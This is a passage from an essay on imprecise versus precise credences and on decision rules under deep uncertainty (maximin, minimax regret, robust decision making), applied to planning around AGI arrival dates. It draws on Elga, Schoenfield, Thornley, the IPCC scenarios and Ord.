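Elga (2010) argues against imprecise credences in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but provides some of the best examples in favour of them. He begins with a biased coin that has landed heads on 83% of several thousand tosses. Anyone who knows this should be about 83% confident that the next toss will land heads. He then imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics or symmetries for estimating how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and it is tempting to answer with a range such as "10% to 80%".

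Defenders of this answer think that even someone with unlimited computing power would be wrong to pick 54% on the same evidence. John Maynard Keynes said much the same about long-range economic questions, such as "the obsolescence of a new invention". He saw no scientific basis for giving them any calculable probability.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, describes throwing an oddly shaped object with sides marked A and B. A person who knows nothing about the object may give A a credence of 50%. A friend then reports 500 earlier throws, half of which landed on A. The person has learned a great deal, but their credence is still 50%. If they had used a set of probabilities, its range would have started wide and narrowed after the friend's report.

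Schoenfield (2012) gives a more exact argument in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*. A detective knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 blame Smith, but the footprints are Jones's. Smith has an alibi and a criminal record, and owned the gun. A lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. The detective is no more confident in one suspect's guilt than in the other's. The detective then learns that 69 eyewitnesses blame Smith, not 68.

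Schoenfield thinks the detective may reasonably still have no idea. If the number had been 69 from the start, the detective would have had no idea then either, and it shouldn't matter when the extra witness turned up. But a precise credence doesn't allow the detective to remain this unsure. If neither suspect's probability is higher than the other's, both are 0.5, and the slightest evidence against Smith must make Smith the more likely culprit. People do respond this way when they learn that a coin they believed to be fair has a slight bias. The detective's attitude is different from a credence of 0.5, and a set of probability functions can represent it. The new evidence slightly raises Smith's probability in every function, but some functions still give Jones the higher probability.

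Ruth could react in the same way to another encouraging benchmark result. Every distribution in her set would move a little earlier, but she would still be unable to answer the question about 2035 and the coin.

DiGiovanni objects to precise credences mainly because they are arbitrary. His example is someone trying to work out whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. There are good considerations on both sides and the person has no principled way to weigh them, so any exact number would favour one weighting over others for no reason. The ends of a range are arbitrary too (why 0.27 and not 0.25?), as DiGiovanni admits. He regards the range as an imperfect model of a belief whose edges are vague, but thinks it is less arbitrary than a single number.

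Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, tries to get everyone to accept some imprecision. Most people would think it silly for a friend to put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, and Clifton doubts that anyone could defend more than about three decimal places. He concludes that objections in principle to imprecision must fail, and that people should argue only about how much is reasonable in each case. One reader replied that 0.50496847 is about as accurate as 0.5, and sounds silly only because giving extra digits implies that they matter. Another said that precision is a standard for ideal reasoners, and that people can only approximate it.

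Even if Clifton is right, his argument makes very little difference to timelines. Ruth's old distribution gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving in each year just before her median and 2.4% in each year just after it. If her credence in AGI by the end of 2035 were uncertain by 0.001 either way, her medians would span less than a month; if it were uncertain by 0.05 either way, they would span a little over three years. To justify a range of medians from 2031 to 2050, she needs a reason to think that her evidence about AGI in particular is very thin or very hard to weigh.

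### Two bets that pay five dollars

Elga thinks that a perfectly rational agent always has precise credences, despite the jellyfish. He argues that imprecise agents may turn down free money.

Elga offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, and tells her about both in advance. She cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and won't change her mind about H between the bets. Elga's example of H is rain tomorrow, but it could also be "AGI arrives by the end of 2035".

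- **Bet A:** lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false.

For an agent with a single credence p in H, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B has one of 25p − 10. She gains from A if p is below 0.6 and from B if p is above 0.4. Every number is either below 0.6 or above 0.4, so a precise agent always accepts at least one bet. Ruth, whose credence runs from 0.27 to 0.70, faces these possibilities:

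| Ruth's choice | If AGI arrives by the end of 2035 | If it doesn't | Expected value across her set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 |
| Accept only A | −$10 | +$15 | −$2.50 to $8.25 |
| Accept only B | +$15 | −$10 | −$3.25 to $7.50 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

DiGiovanni favours a rule called maximality, on which an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility on every distribution in the set. If Ruth considers each bet by itself, maximality allows her to refuse it, because both bet A and bet B lose money in expectation on some of her distributions. She can therefore refuse both and end up with nothing. This isn't a Dutch book, because she loses no money, but accepting both would have earned her $5 whatever happens with AGI.

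The simplest of several replies Elga considers is that a rational agent may refuse both bets, a view the philosopher Isaac Levi accepted. Elga responds only by asking readers to imagine an agent who wants only money and knowingly passes up a certain $5. He trusts them to find her irrational, and most readers probably will.

Another reply is that Ruth should bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range. This would stop her refusing both bets, but Elga points out that it also defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence about the stranger's bag doesn't justify a credence of exactly 45%, it would be odd if it justified paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste. The choice of midpoint also matters, because the midpoint of Ruth's credences for 2035 is 0.485, which suggests a median of about 2036, while the midpoint of her medians is around 2040.

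Alternatively, acting might narrow the range. When Ruth refuses bet A, she would drop every distribution on which A was worth taking, keep only credences between 0.60 and 0.70, and so accept bet B. Elga objects that people would then become confident of rain by putting on a raincoat. This objection seems decisive, because Ruth learns nothing about AI by turning down a bet and so has no reason to change her forecast.

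The most promising reply is that she should choose a plan for both bets. Refusing both is worse than accepting both on every distribution, so maximality rules it out as a plan. She may still plan to refuse A and accept B, and when B comes she sticks to the plan. Elga objects that she could have refused B if it had been the only bet offered. The money at stake in B is the same whether or not she has already refused A, and money is all she cares about, so he thinks the same choices must be rational in both cases. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

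A closely related proposal is that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga makes the same objection to it, since an agent who must avoid irrational sequences can't refuse B once she has refused A.

I think planning survives this objection, because it never requires Ruth to do anything she would rather not do. Her beliefs leave open whether to accept bet B, and the plan settles it. If she preferred to refuse the bet, it would be fair to ask why she should keep to the plan, but she has no such preference. DiGiovanni gives a similar defence, citing what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls "wise choice". He has to reject the assumption, in Elga's case against planning, that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen.

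Ruth could plan because she knew about both bets in advance, but people don't know in advance every choice they will face that depends on when AGI arrives. An imprecise agent has to keep track of her earlier choices to avoid refusing both bets, whereas a precise agent with a settled credence will never refuse both, even if she has forgotten the first by the time she hears of the second.

### Whether preferences must be complete

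People who work on AI safety have had much the same argument about preferences in general. For years they cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly proved that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy whatever happens. Thornley (2023) replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists.

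In the best known of the theorems people cite, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these is completeness, the part of Savage's first condition that requires an answer to every comparison. The theorem does not imply that anything bad will happen to an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Savage's theorem assumes completeness too, so neither theorem can show Ruth that her preferences must be complete.

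A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that their assumptions may not hold. This seems unfair to Thornley, because people did use coherence theorems to argue that agents must have complete preferences, which the theorems assume, whereas nobody uses a voting theorem to prove its own assumptions.

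A better reply shows directly how incomplete preferences can go wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. This differs from indifference, since someone indifferent between anchovy and each of the others would also have to be indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom. Suppose this person has a pepperoni pizza. They might swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for mushroom, since they have no preference against either trade. They would then have a pizza they like less than the one they started with.

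Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a rule for avoiding this, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed for agents with incomplete preferences in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Petersen's agent chooses from the plans that are acceptable now, avoiding any that were worse than another plan available earlier. At the start, ending up with mushroom was worse than keeping the pepperoni, so an agent who has swapped pepperoni for anchovy will refuse the mushroom, even though they don't prefer anchovy to mushroom.

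Petersen distinguishes agents who can't be forced into a certain loss from agents who also never pass up a certain gain. Elga's bets are a problem only for the second condition. Petersen's rule is meant to satisfy both, so an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to make dominated choices, as long as it chooses between plans and remembers what it could have had.

Critics answer that such an agent may end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, a problem they call trammelling. Someone who has traded pepperoni for anchovy and now refuses to trade anchovy for mushroom looks just like someone who prefers anchovy to mushroom. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one critic argued that Petersen's rule makes all the trammelling happen at the start, when the agent picks a plan, rather than preventing it.

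Trammelling could easily mislead someone trying to work out Ruth's median, though it would not make her irrational. With the same beliefs, she could either refuse bet A and accept bet B, or accept A and refuse B. The first pair of choices fits a single credence of 0.6 or more in AGI by the end of 2035, and so a median before then. The second fits a credence of 0.4 or less, and so a later median.

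### When learning widens a credence

Imprecise credences have another strange consequence, called dilation, in which learning something can make a credence less precise. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin where Ruth can't see it. If it lands heads, the friend writes "AGI will arrive by the end of 2035" on a card, and if it lands tails, "AGI will not arrive by the end of 2035". The friend puts the card face down. How likely is the sentence on the card to be true?

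If F is the probability of AGI by the end of 2035, the probability that the card is true is ½F + ½(1 − F), which is ½ for any value of F. Every distribution in Ruth's set gives this value, so her credence is exactly 0.5. Then she turns the card over. If it says that AGI will arrive by then, her credence that the card is true widens to 0.27–0.70. If it says the opposite, her credence widens to 0.30–0.73. She knew before looking that either message would replace her precise credence with a wide range.

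This could affect what she does. Suppose a ticket costs $0.45 and pays $1 if the card is true. Before she looks, the ticket has an expected profit of five cents on every distribution, so she should buy it. After she looks, it has an expected loss on some of her distributions, so maximality allows her to refuse it. She therefore has some reason to leave the card face down, although looking is free. A precise agent who maximises expected utility never has a reason to avoid free information of this kind.

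Schoenfield builds a case with the same structure. A fair coin toss determined which of two cells holds Smith and which holds Jones, and a new eyewitness tells the detective that the person in Cell 1 is guilty. The detective should now be slightly more confident that the culprit is in Cell 1. Tomorrow the detective will learn who is in which cell and will again have no idea who is guilty. This conflicts with the plausible principle that people should adopt today any opinion they know they will rationally hold tomorrow with more information.

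Dilation is easier to understand if we take the distributions one at a time. On Ruth's old distribution, her credence in the card stays at 0.5 when she turns it over. On the earliest, it becomes 0.70 or 0.30, depending on what the card shows, and these average 0.5. Each distribution responds to the card just as a precise agent would. The range widens because the card now bears on a question that Ruth never had a settled view about, and that the coin had previously made irrelevant. I think this explains dilation, but it doesn't remove the awkward result about the ticket.

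Schoenfield's own solution is to separate what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. She thinks evidence always supports a precise credence, but people with limited minds need not have one. This would excuse Ruth from naming a single median, but it doesn't help Levi or DiGiovanni, who think some evidence doesn't support a single number.

### Testing the two approaches

Radzvilas and colleagues programmed precise and imprecise players and had them bet on tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In each game a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on another. A random number δ between 0 and 1 set the stakes. A bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, and a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ. A player who abstained won and lost nothing. Each test had 1,000 games, and the coin's chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

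With these stakes, a player whose credence in heads is p expects to gain p − δ by betting on heads and δ − p by betting on tails. A player with a precise credence therefore bets on heads when p is above δ and on tails when p is below it. If a player's credence is a range and δ falls inside it, neither bet has the higher expected gain for every value in the range.

The precise player, "Stan", began by treating every possible bias as equally likely and always chose the bet with the highest expected payoff. The imprecise players began with a set of beliefs, some leaning towards heads and some towards tails. There is no standard way to make decisions with such a set, so Radzvilas and colleagues tried nine decision rules.

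Stan made significantly higher average profits than all the imprecise players. His lead was most consistent when the coin was strongly biased. Some imprecise players equalled him on other coins, but none did better. He was also the best at avoiding an overall loss, which is surprising because people often recommend imprecise credences as the cautious choice. Even a few tosses carried useful information, and Stan acted on it while the imprecise players were still abstaining or making worse bets. In the long run, the two approaches generally lead to the same behaviour.

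This is good evidence for precision in repeated bets with quick feedback, though Radzvilas and colleagues don't think it should make anyone abandon imprecise credences. AGI timelines are a harder case. Forecasters get feedback on intermediate milestones, but AGI will arrive at most once, so they can't learn its probability from hundreds of trials, as they could learn a coin's bias.

*The Learning Trap*, an essay published by the forum user dan.pandori (2026), reports another set of simulations that test how much the feedback matters. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 designed the experiments, ran them and wrote up the results. In one experiment, agents had 500 steps in which they could try out ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, or take a safe option worth zero. Over 300 runs, a precise agent earned about 661 on average. An imprecise agent that picked at random among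 the options it couldn't rule out earned about 670, which is not significantly different. A third agent had the same imprecise beliefs but did nothing unless a project looked good on every distribution. It never tried a project, so it learned nothing and earned zero.

In another experiment, agents made a single decision with evenly balanced evidence and no feedback. Acting on a precise best guess did no better than tossing a coin. Imprecision itself did no harm in either experiment. The heavy losses came from agents doing nothing because they couldn't compare the options. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction. He thinks that when a person's beliefs about the consequences don't favour either option, they should choose on other grounds, such as moral duties.

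### Acting as if there were one number

The usual practical argument for precise probabilities is that they work. DiGiovanni quotes Gregory Lewis's point that forecasters give exact probabilities on murky geopolitical questions and do better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that an imprecise forecast isn't a random one, and that success on such questions may not carry over to the far future. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out. A five-year limit would leave room for forecasts of AGI by the end of 2027 but not by 2050, so a forecaster might reasonably be much more precise about the next few years than about later ones.

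DiGiovanni argues more broadly that people who want to help everyone, including those in the far future, often have no reason to prefer one action to another. In August 2026 the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, held an essay competition for criticisms of that argument. Several entries defended acting on a best guess.

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West compares the problem to chess. A move that wins a pawn may turn out to be a blunder once a player notices that a piece is pinned, and there may always be something else to notice. But chess engines estimate how likely further search is to change their evaluation, and when the chance is low enough, they stop and play the best move they have found. A forecaster could likewise settle on a number once further thought is unlikely to change it. AGI timelines don't look settled enough for this yet, given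 how far the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved in both directions between 2025 and 2026. West's rule would still let a forecaster who has to decide now use their current number.

Thornley won the competition with an argument that starts from imprecise credences and ends up close to precise ones. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) published the judges' comments on it in *Results*. Ruth's choice between three projects can illustrate the argument. The early-AGI project is worth 10 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, the late-AGI project is worth 10 if it doesn't, and each is worth nothing otherwise. A safe project is worth 4 either way. Across Ruth's set of distributions, the early-AGI project has an expected value between 2.7 and 7.0, and the late-AGI project between 3.0 and 7.3. Maximality doesn't rule out the safe project in favour of either of them. Yet the safe project isn't the best option on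 any of her distributions, and tossing a coin to choose between the other two has an expected value of 5 on all of them.

Thornley concludes that Ruth should reject any option that isn't best on any of her distributions, and may choose any option that is uniquely best on one of them. She can easily find such an option by asking herself what number she would give if forced to name one, and then maximising expected utility with it. She would then be acting as if she had a precise credence, even though she denies having one.

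Clifton, one of the judges, called it "a really neat argument" but was not persuaded. An option that is best on one distribution may be terrible on another, so he thinks being best on one is very weak support for an option and shouldn't outweigh other moral considerations. He also doubts that people can tell which real options pass the test. The judges, including DiGiovanni, reported that none of the 76 entries had significantly changed their minds.

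Applying Thornley's rule to one decision at a time creates another problem, because Ruth can use a different distribution for each. She could cash in her pension because that is best if her median is 2031, then begin fifteen years of training because that is best if her median is 2050. The rule permits each choice, but together they could leave her worse off on every distribution than keeping the pension and skipping the training. To avoid this, she must either choose the pension and the training as a single plan or use one distribution for both.

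## Can one plan well without a distribution?

Policy analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes or the model that would produce them. Arrival dates for AGI look like a good example. Some methods for choosing a plan under deep uncertainty compare what each plan would achieve in each possible future, without considering how likely those futures are. If these methods work, someone like Yudkowsky could decline to name a year and plan just as well as anyone else.

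### Three projects

Suppose Ruth has five years of work to allocate, starting in January 2027. She can do a quick project, which pays off almost at once, or a five-year project, which is worthless if AGI arrives before she finishes. She can also split her time between them. "Early" means AGI arrives by the end of 2031, and "late" means it arrives after that or never.

| Project | Payoff if AGI is early | Payoff if AGI is late | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
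|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Five-year | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Split | 7 | 24 | 7 | 6 |

The split pays more than the average of the other two (5 and 20) because the first months on each project achieve the most.

One rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald made prominent in the 1940s. Under this rule, Ruth chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. That is the quick project, which guarantees her 10.

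Minimax regret is less pessimistic. Regret here means the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same future. If AGI is late, the quick project yields 10 when Ruth could have had 30, so its regret is 20. If AGI is early, the five-year project yields 0 when she could have had 10, so its regret is 10. The split has a regret of 3 if AGI is early and 6 if it is late. Its largest regret, 6, is the smallest of the three, so under this rule Ruth should choose the split. Savage proposed the rule in 1951, three years before he published his axioms.

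Someone who maximises expected value needs p, the probability that AGI is early. The quick project is worth 10 whatever p is, the five-year project is worth 30(1 − p), and the split is worth 24 − 17p. The five-year project and the split are equally good at p = 6/13, or about 0.46. The split and the quick project are equally good at p = 14/17, or about 0.82. So the best choice is:

- the five-year project if p is below 0.46;
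- the split if p is between 0.46 and 0.82;
- the quick project if p is above 0.82.

### How much of a distribution Ruth needs

On Ruth's old distribution, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 was 0.34, so she should choose the five-year project. Nothing she believed about the years after 2031 affected that choice, including her median and her 10% for "never". A forecaster with the same 0.34 and a median of 2090 would make the same choice. Ruth only needs to know whether the chance is below 0.46, not its exact value, and many people who would refuse to draw a whole curve could answer that question.

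Getting the answer slightly wrong does little harm. The five-year project beats the split by 6 − 13p in expected value, so if p is really 0.50, choosing the five-year project loses her half a point. If her credence is imprecise and runs from 0.15 to 0.50, she still has a good reason to choose the five-year project without settling on a number. That range rules out the quick project, and within it the five-year project is never more than 0.5 short of the best option, whereas the split can be 4 short.

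A single threshold is enough here because the choice is simple. If Ruth were also considering three-year and ten-year projects, she would need to think about F(2029) and F(2036) as well. With enough options, she would have to sketch most of a distribution. But she would do it one decision at a time, and she could stop once further estimates no longer affected her plans.

### Hidden probabilities

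Using maximin, Ruth chose the quick project, as she would have if she maximised expected value and thought AGI at least 82% likely by the end of 2031. Using minimax regret, she chose the split, as if her probability were between 46% and 82%. Neither rule uses probabilities, but under either one Ruth would act as though she had a fairly definite view about the next five years.

The view would also be strange, because it would change with the payoffs. Suppose Ruth can choose only between the quick and five-year projects. If the five-year project pays 11 when AGI is late, choosing the quick one makes sense for anyone who gives early AGI more than a 9% chance. If it pays 300, choosing the quick one makes sense only above 97%. Under maximin, Ruth would choose the quick project both times, so she would seem to become almost certain of early AGI because the reward for late AGI had increased.

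Minimax regret takes some account of the larger reward, but adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose a fourth project becomes available, which loses 20 if AGI is early and pays 45 if it is late. The best late payoff is now 45, so the largest regrets become 35 for the quick project, 15 for the five-year project, 21 for the split and 30 for the new one. Under this rule, Ruth should now switch from the split to the five-year project, even though she has learned nothing about AI, neither project has changed, and she isn't going to choose the new one.

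Both rules also depend on which futures Ruth includes. If she adds a future in which AGI arrives next month and makes all her work worthless, every project has a worst payoff of zero, so maximin ranks them equally. She could leave that future out because it is too unlikely to worry about, but that is a judgement about probability. Adding this particular future doesn't change what minimax regret recommends, since she would have nothing to regret if every project were worthless.

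Because of these faults, neither rule looks like a good general substitute for probabilities. Maximin is still sensible when the worst outcome is intolerable and avoiding it requires giving up little, though an agent using a rough probability would usually make the same choice.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a more practical method called robust decision making (RDM), which aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change.

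Analysts usually begin with a forecast and work towards a policy. Lempert (2020) describes RDM as running the analysis "backwards". It starts with a proposed strategy, looks for futures in which the strategy would fail, and uses those futures to improve it. He divides the work into five steps, which Ruth could follow like this:

1. **Frame the decision.** She lists her goals, her options and what she is unsure about. Say she wants a payoff of at least 5 whatever happens, and is unsure when AGI will arrive and whether the long project will really take five years.
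2. **Evaluate the strategies in many futures.** She calculates how each option would do under every combination of arrival date and project length, without weighting any combination by its probability. In real applications, Lempert says, analysts run their models thousands to millions of times.
3. **Look for vulnerabilities.** She searches the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure. The long project fails whenever AGI arrives before it is finished. If it overruns by two years, even AGI in 2033 is too early.
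4. **Compare the trade-offs.** The five-year project pays 6 more than the split if AGI is late, and 7 less if AGI is early.
5. **Add new futures and strategies.** Knowing where the long project fails, she redesigns it to produce useful results after two years. The new version pays 5 if AGI is early and 27 if it is late. She then tests it in the same way.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the steps as a cycle that decision makers repeat until they settle on a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. Lempert's examples include a 2016 transport plan for the Sacramento region in California, where officials wanted to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases. Analysts used an algorithm to find the conditions under which the plan would miss its goals.

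The fifth step seems the most valuable. Maximin, minimax regret and expected value can only rank the options Ruth already has, but she found a better one by searching for failures. The redesigned project meets her minimum of 5, which the original didn't, and its largest regret is 5, less than the split's.

Planners who use RDM still need to think about likelihood. The redesigned project gives up 3 if AGI is late to gain 5 if AGI is early, which is worthwhile only if the chance of early AGI is above 0.375. Ruth could ignore that chance and insist on her minimum payoff, but that cautious rule has much the same faults as maximin. RAND describes RDM as combining the best of scenarios and probabilistic methods. It helps someone like Ruth find out which probability matters before she has to estimate it.

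### The climate scenarios of 2000

Climate researchers have argued for twenty-five years about whether one can plan well without probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. The panel used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions, and assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. It wrote that there was no single most likely or "best-guess" scenario.

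The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that to combat global warming, people must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, two of the scenario authors, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

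There are good arguments both for and against assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall should care whether a dangerous rise in sea level has a 1% chance or a 50% chance. But future emissions depend on inventions and political decisions, including decisions people make after reading the scenarios. The probability of very high emissions is partly the probability that governments will ignore the warning, and a government can hardly treat its own future decisions as events outside its control.

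Other scientists needed probabilities and supplied their own. In July 2001, Wigley and Sarah Raper wanted to estimate how likely different amounts of warming were, which required a probability distribution for emissions (Wigley 2001). They quoted the IPCC authors' refusal to give one, then assumed that all 35 of the scenarios they used were equally likely. Wigley acknowledged that this produced a rather uneven spread of heating effects. Equal weights also make the answer depend on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC authors happened to write. Ten more high-emissions scenarios would have made high emissions more likely in the calculation.

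The later sets of scenarios the IPCC used also had no probabilities, but other researchers continued to assign them. The argument intensified again in 2020 over proposals to use more realistic scenarios and say how likely they were. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), Lawrence and two co-authors, including Lempert, rejected this approach to assessing climate risk.

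The precedent suggests that if forecasters refuse to give a distribution for AGI, readers will make up their own probabilities, which may well be worse than the forecasters'. The argument about political decisions applies to AI mainly for governments, which could delay AGI by regulating it. A student choosing a degree has almost no influence over the date, and can treat it as outside their control, much as the town treats the sea.

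### The argument over *AI 2027*

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder" by extrapolating the length of tasks AI could complete. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the last. Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, however short the initial tasks are. When a Reddit user reduced the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median for superhuman coders was still 2035.

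titotal then drew six curves that could all be said to fit the data, given a plausible reason for ignoring some of it. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on such a model, and advised them to look for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if they were mistaken.

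Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Other readers argued about the advice. One agreed that people should mostly avoid plans that would be disastrous if AGI came late, but thought it hard to find a robust plan without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility was. Another suggested using a wide collection of models, including some on which progress stalls, and giving the *AI 2027* model very little weight, which is sensible but still requires a probability distribution over the models.

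The most detailed reply came from someone who works on AI governance and agreed with most of the technical criticism. This person argued that inaction is also a bet, because people who ignore a bad model still act on some other model, often an unstated one such as "staying in your current job is usually the right move". The life decisions this person could find people making because of *AI 2027* were mostly things like saving less for a few years or putting off having children, which seemed reasonable hedges even if AGI came later.

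Robust plans may not exist, or may not be very good in any future. The political options over the next two to five years are very different from those over two to five decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to work with the current US administration immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade acquiring expertise. Someone who tries to do both may do them poorly.

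Whether this is right depends on the payoffs. In Ruth's table, the split did well enough in both futures to be the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. Suppose instead that its payoff were only 4 if AGI was early and 14 if it was late. Then it would never have the highest expected value, whatever probability she gave to early AGI, and titotal's advice would not help her. She would have to choose between the quick project and the five-year one, and the choice would depend on whether she thought early AGI was more than two-thirds likely.

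Elsewhere the advice works well, though it may favour people who take early AGI seriously. Consider a precaution that costs $1 and saves $20 if AGI is early. It is worth taking if the chance of early AGI is above 5%, and it is hard to see how anyone *extremely* uncertain could be confident that the chance is lower. So titotal's uncertainty is a reason to take cheap precautions as well as a reason not to gamble everything on 2027.

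### Two years' warning

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky suggests a different way to plan without a date. He advises people with no special knowledge about timing to adopt a general policy that needs no more than two years of warning. They should expect even less warning if they aren't watching closely for signs and taking them seriously. His evidence is that people often misjudge how close big inventions are until the last moment. Two years before the first aeroplane flight in 1903, and two years before the first nuclear weapons in 1945, some people said the invention was fifty years away.

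Two famous surprises are not much evidence about how much warning people usually get. But the advice is attractive for someone who won't name a year, because it concerns how long people will have once they can see AGI coming, not when AGI will arrive. They could have two years whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2068.

In Ruth's case, such a policy could do better than any of her three projects. Suppose the quick project takes six months, and she is sure to get two years' warning. She can begin the five-year project now and switch to the quick one if the warning comes. She then gets 10 if AGI is early and 30 if it is late. Each is the best possible payoff in that future, so she doesn't need probabilities to choose this policy.

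The policy fails if the quick project takes three years, because she would have to start before the warning. International treaties, new research fields and senior careers in government take much longer. Under a two-year policy, such work must begin before anyone knows the date, but there isn't time to begin all of it. To decide which long projects to start, people still need some idea of how likely they are to finish each one.

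Ruth must also recognise the warning. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 might be one. If she abandons the five-year project because of it and AGI turns out to be late, she loses 20. Deciding whether a warning is good enough to act on is also a judgement about probability, though perhaps an easier one than choosing a date many years ahead.

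### Ord's two warnings

Toby Ord publishes a full distribution and is happy to sum it up as "we don't know", but he warns against two ways of misusing that answer.

He worries that a government minister who hears this answer will feel free to assume whichever date is most convenient and carry on as usual. In his interview with Wiblin, he compares the minister to the residents of a town near a volcano, where experts disagree about whether it could erupt within a year or only after ten. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should also start on the earthworks, in case it has ten years. The residents can agree to do both without agreeing on a date.

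Planning for the most likely date would be a mistake as well. In his essay for Forethought, Ord divides the Kokotajlo distribution he uses as an example into US presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be unprepared for futures with a combined probability of 65%.

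Ord also warns against letting fear of regret drive decisions. He estimates that a book takes about five years to go from first idea to having an effect. If transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it, he would feel awful about the wasted years. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the project keeps 80% of its expected value. In the transcript of 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that people are too afraid of feeling like "a chump", and that no textbook on rationality recommends making decisions that way.

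The minimax regret rule found in textbooks differs from the feeling Ord describes. In Ruth's table, the five-year project has a regret of 10 if AGI is early, and she would feel it keenly because she would have done years of useless work. The quick project has a regret of 20 if AGI is late, but she might never notice, because she would have a finished project and no clear idea of what she had missed. Someone trying to avoid feeling foolish would therefore choose the quick project. Under minimax regret, both losses count, and the split is the best choice. Ord would presumably reject minimax regret too when it conflicted with expected value.

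Ord's case for long projects generalises. Suppose a long project is worth k times as much as a quick one if it succeeds, and nothing if AGI comes first. It then has the higher expected value as long as the chance of AGI coming first is below 1 − 1/k. That limit is 67% for a project worth three times as much and 90% for one worth ten times as much. Ord thinks differences of this size between projects are quite common, so even a 50% chance of being too late needn't rule out a long project.

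Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that work aimed at early AGI has other advantages. Fewer people are doing it, early AGI is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. If these advantages make work that pays off before early AGI matter twice as much as other work, the limit for Ruth's five-year project against the quick one falls from 67% to 50%. If they make it matter four times as much, the limit falls to 33%, and Ruth, at 34%, should slightly prefer the quick project. People who agree about timelines can therefore disagree about what to work on.

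Ord accepts Greenblatt's points but denies that they apply to everyone. A person with a good chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035 may have no short-term option that is nearly as good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

Ord would like governments and the AI safety community to have somebody working on each plausible timeframe, while individuals specialise in whatever suits them. This is a good answer to the worry that robust plans don't exist, since a group can prepare for both early and late AGI even when no single person can do both well. But somebody still has to decide how many people and how much money to put into each timeframe. Ord advises giving early AGI somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, and a funder needs at least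 a rough idea of that probability to follow his advice.

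## Does writing down a distribution improve the forecast?

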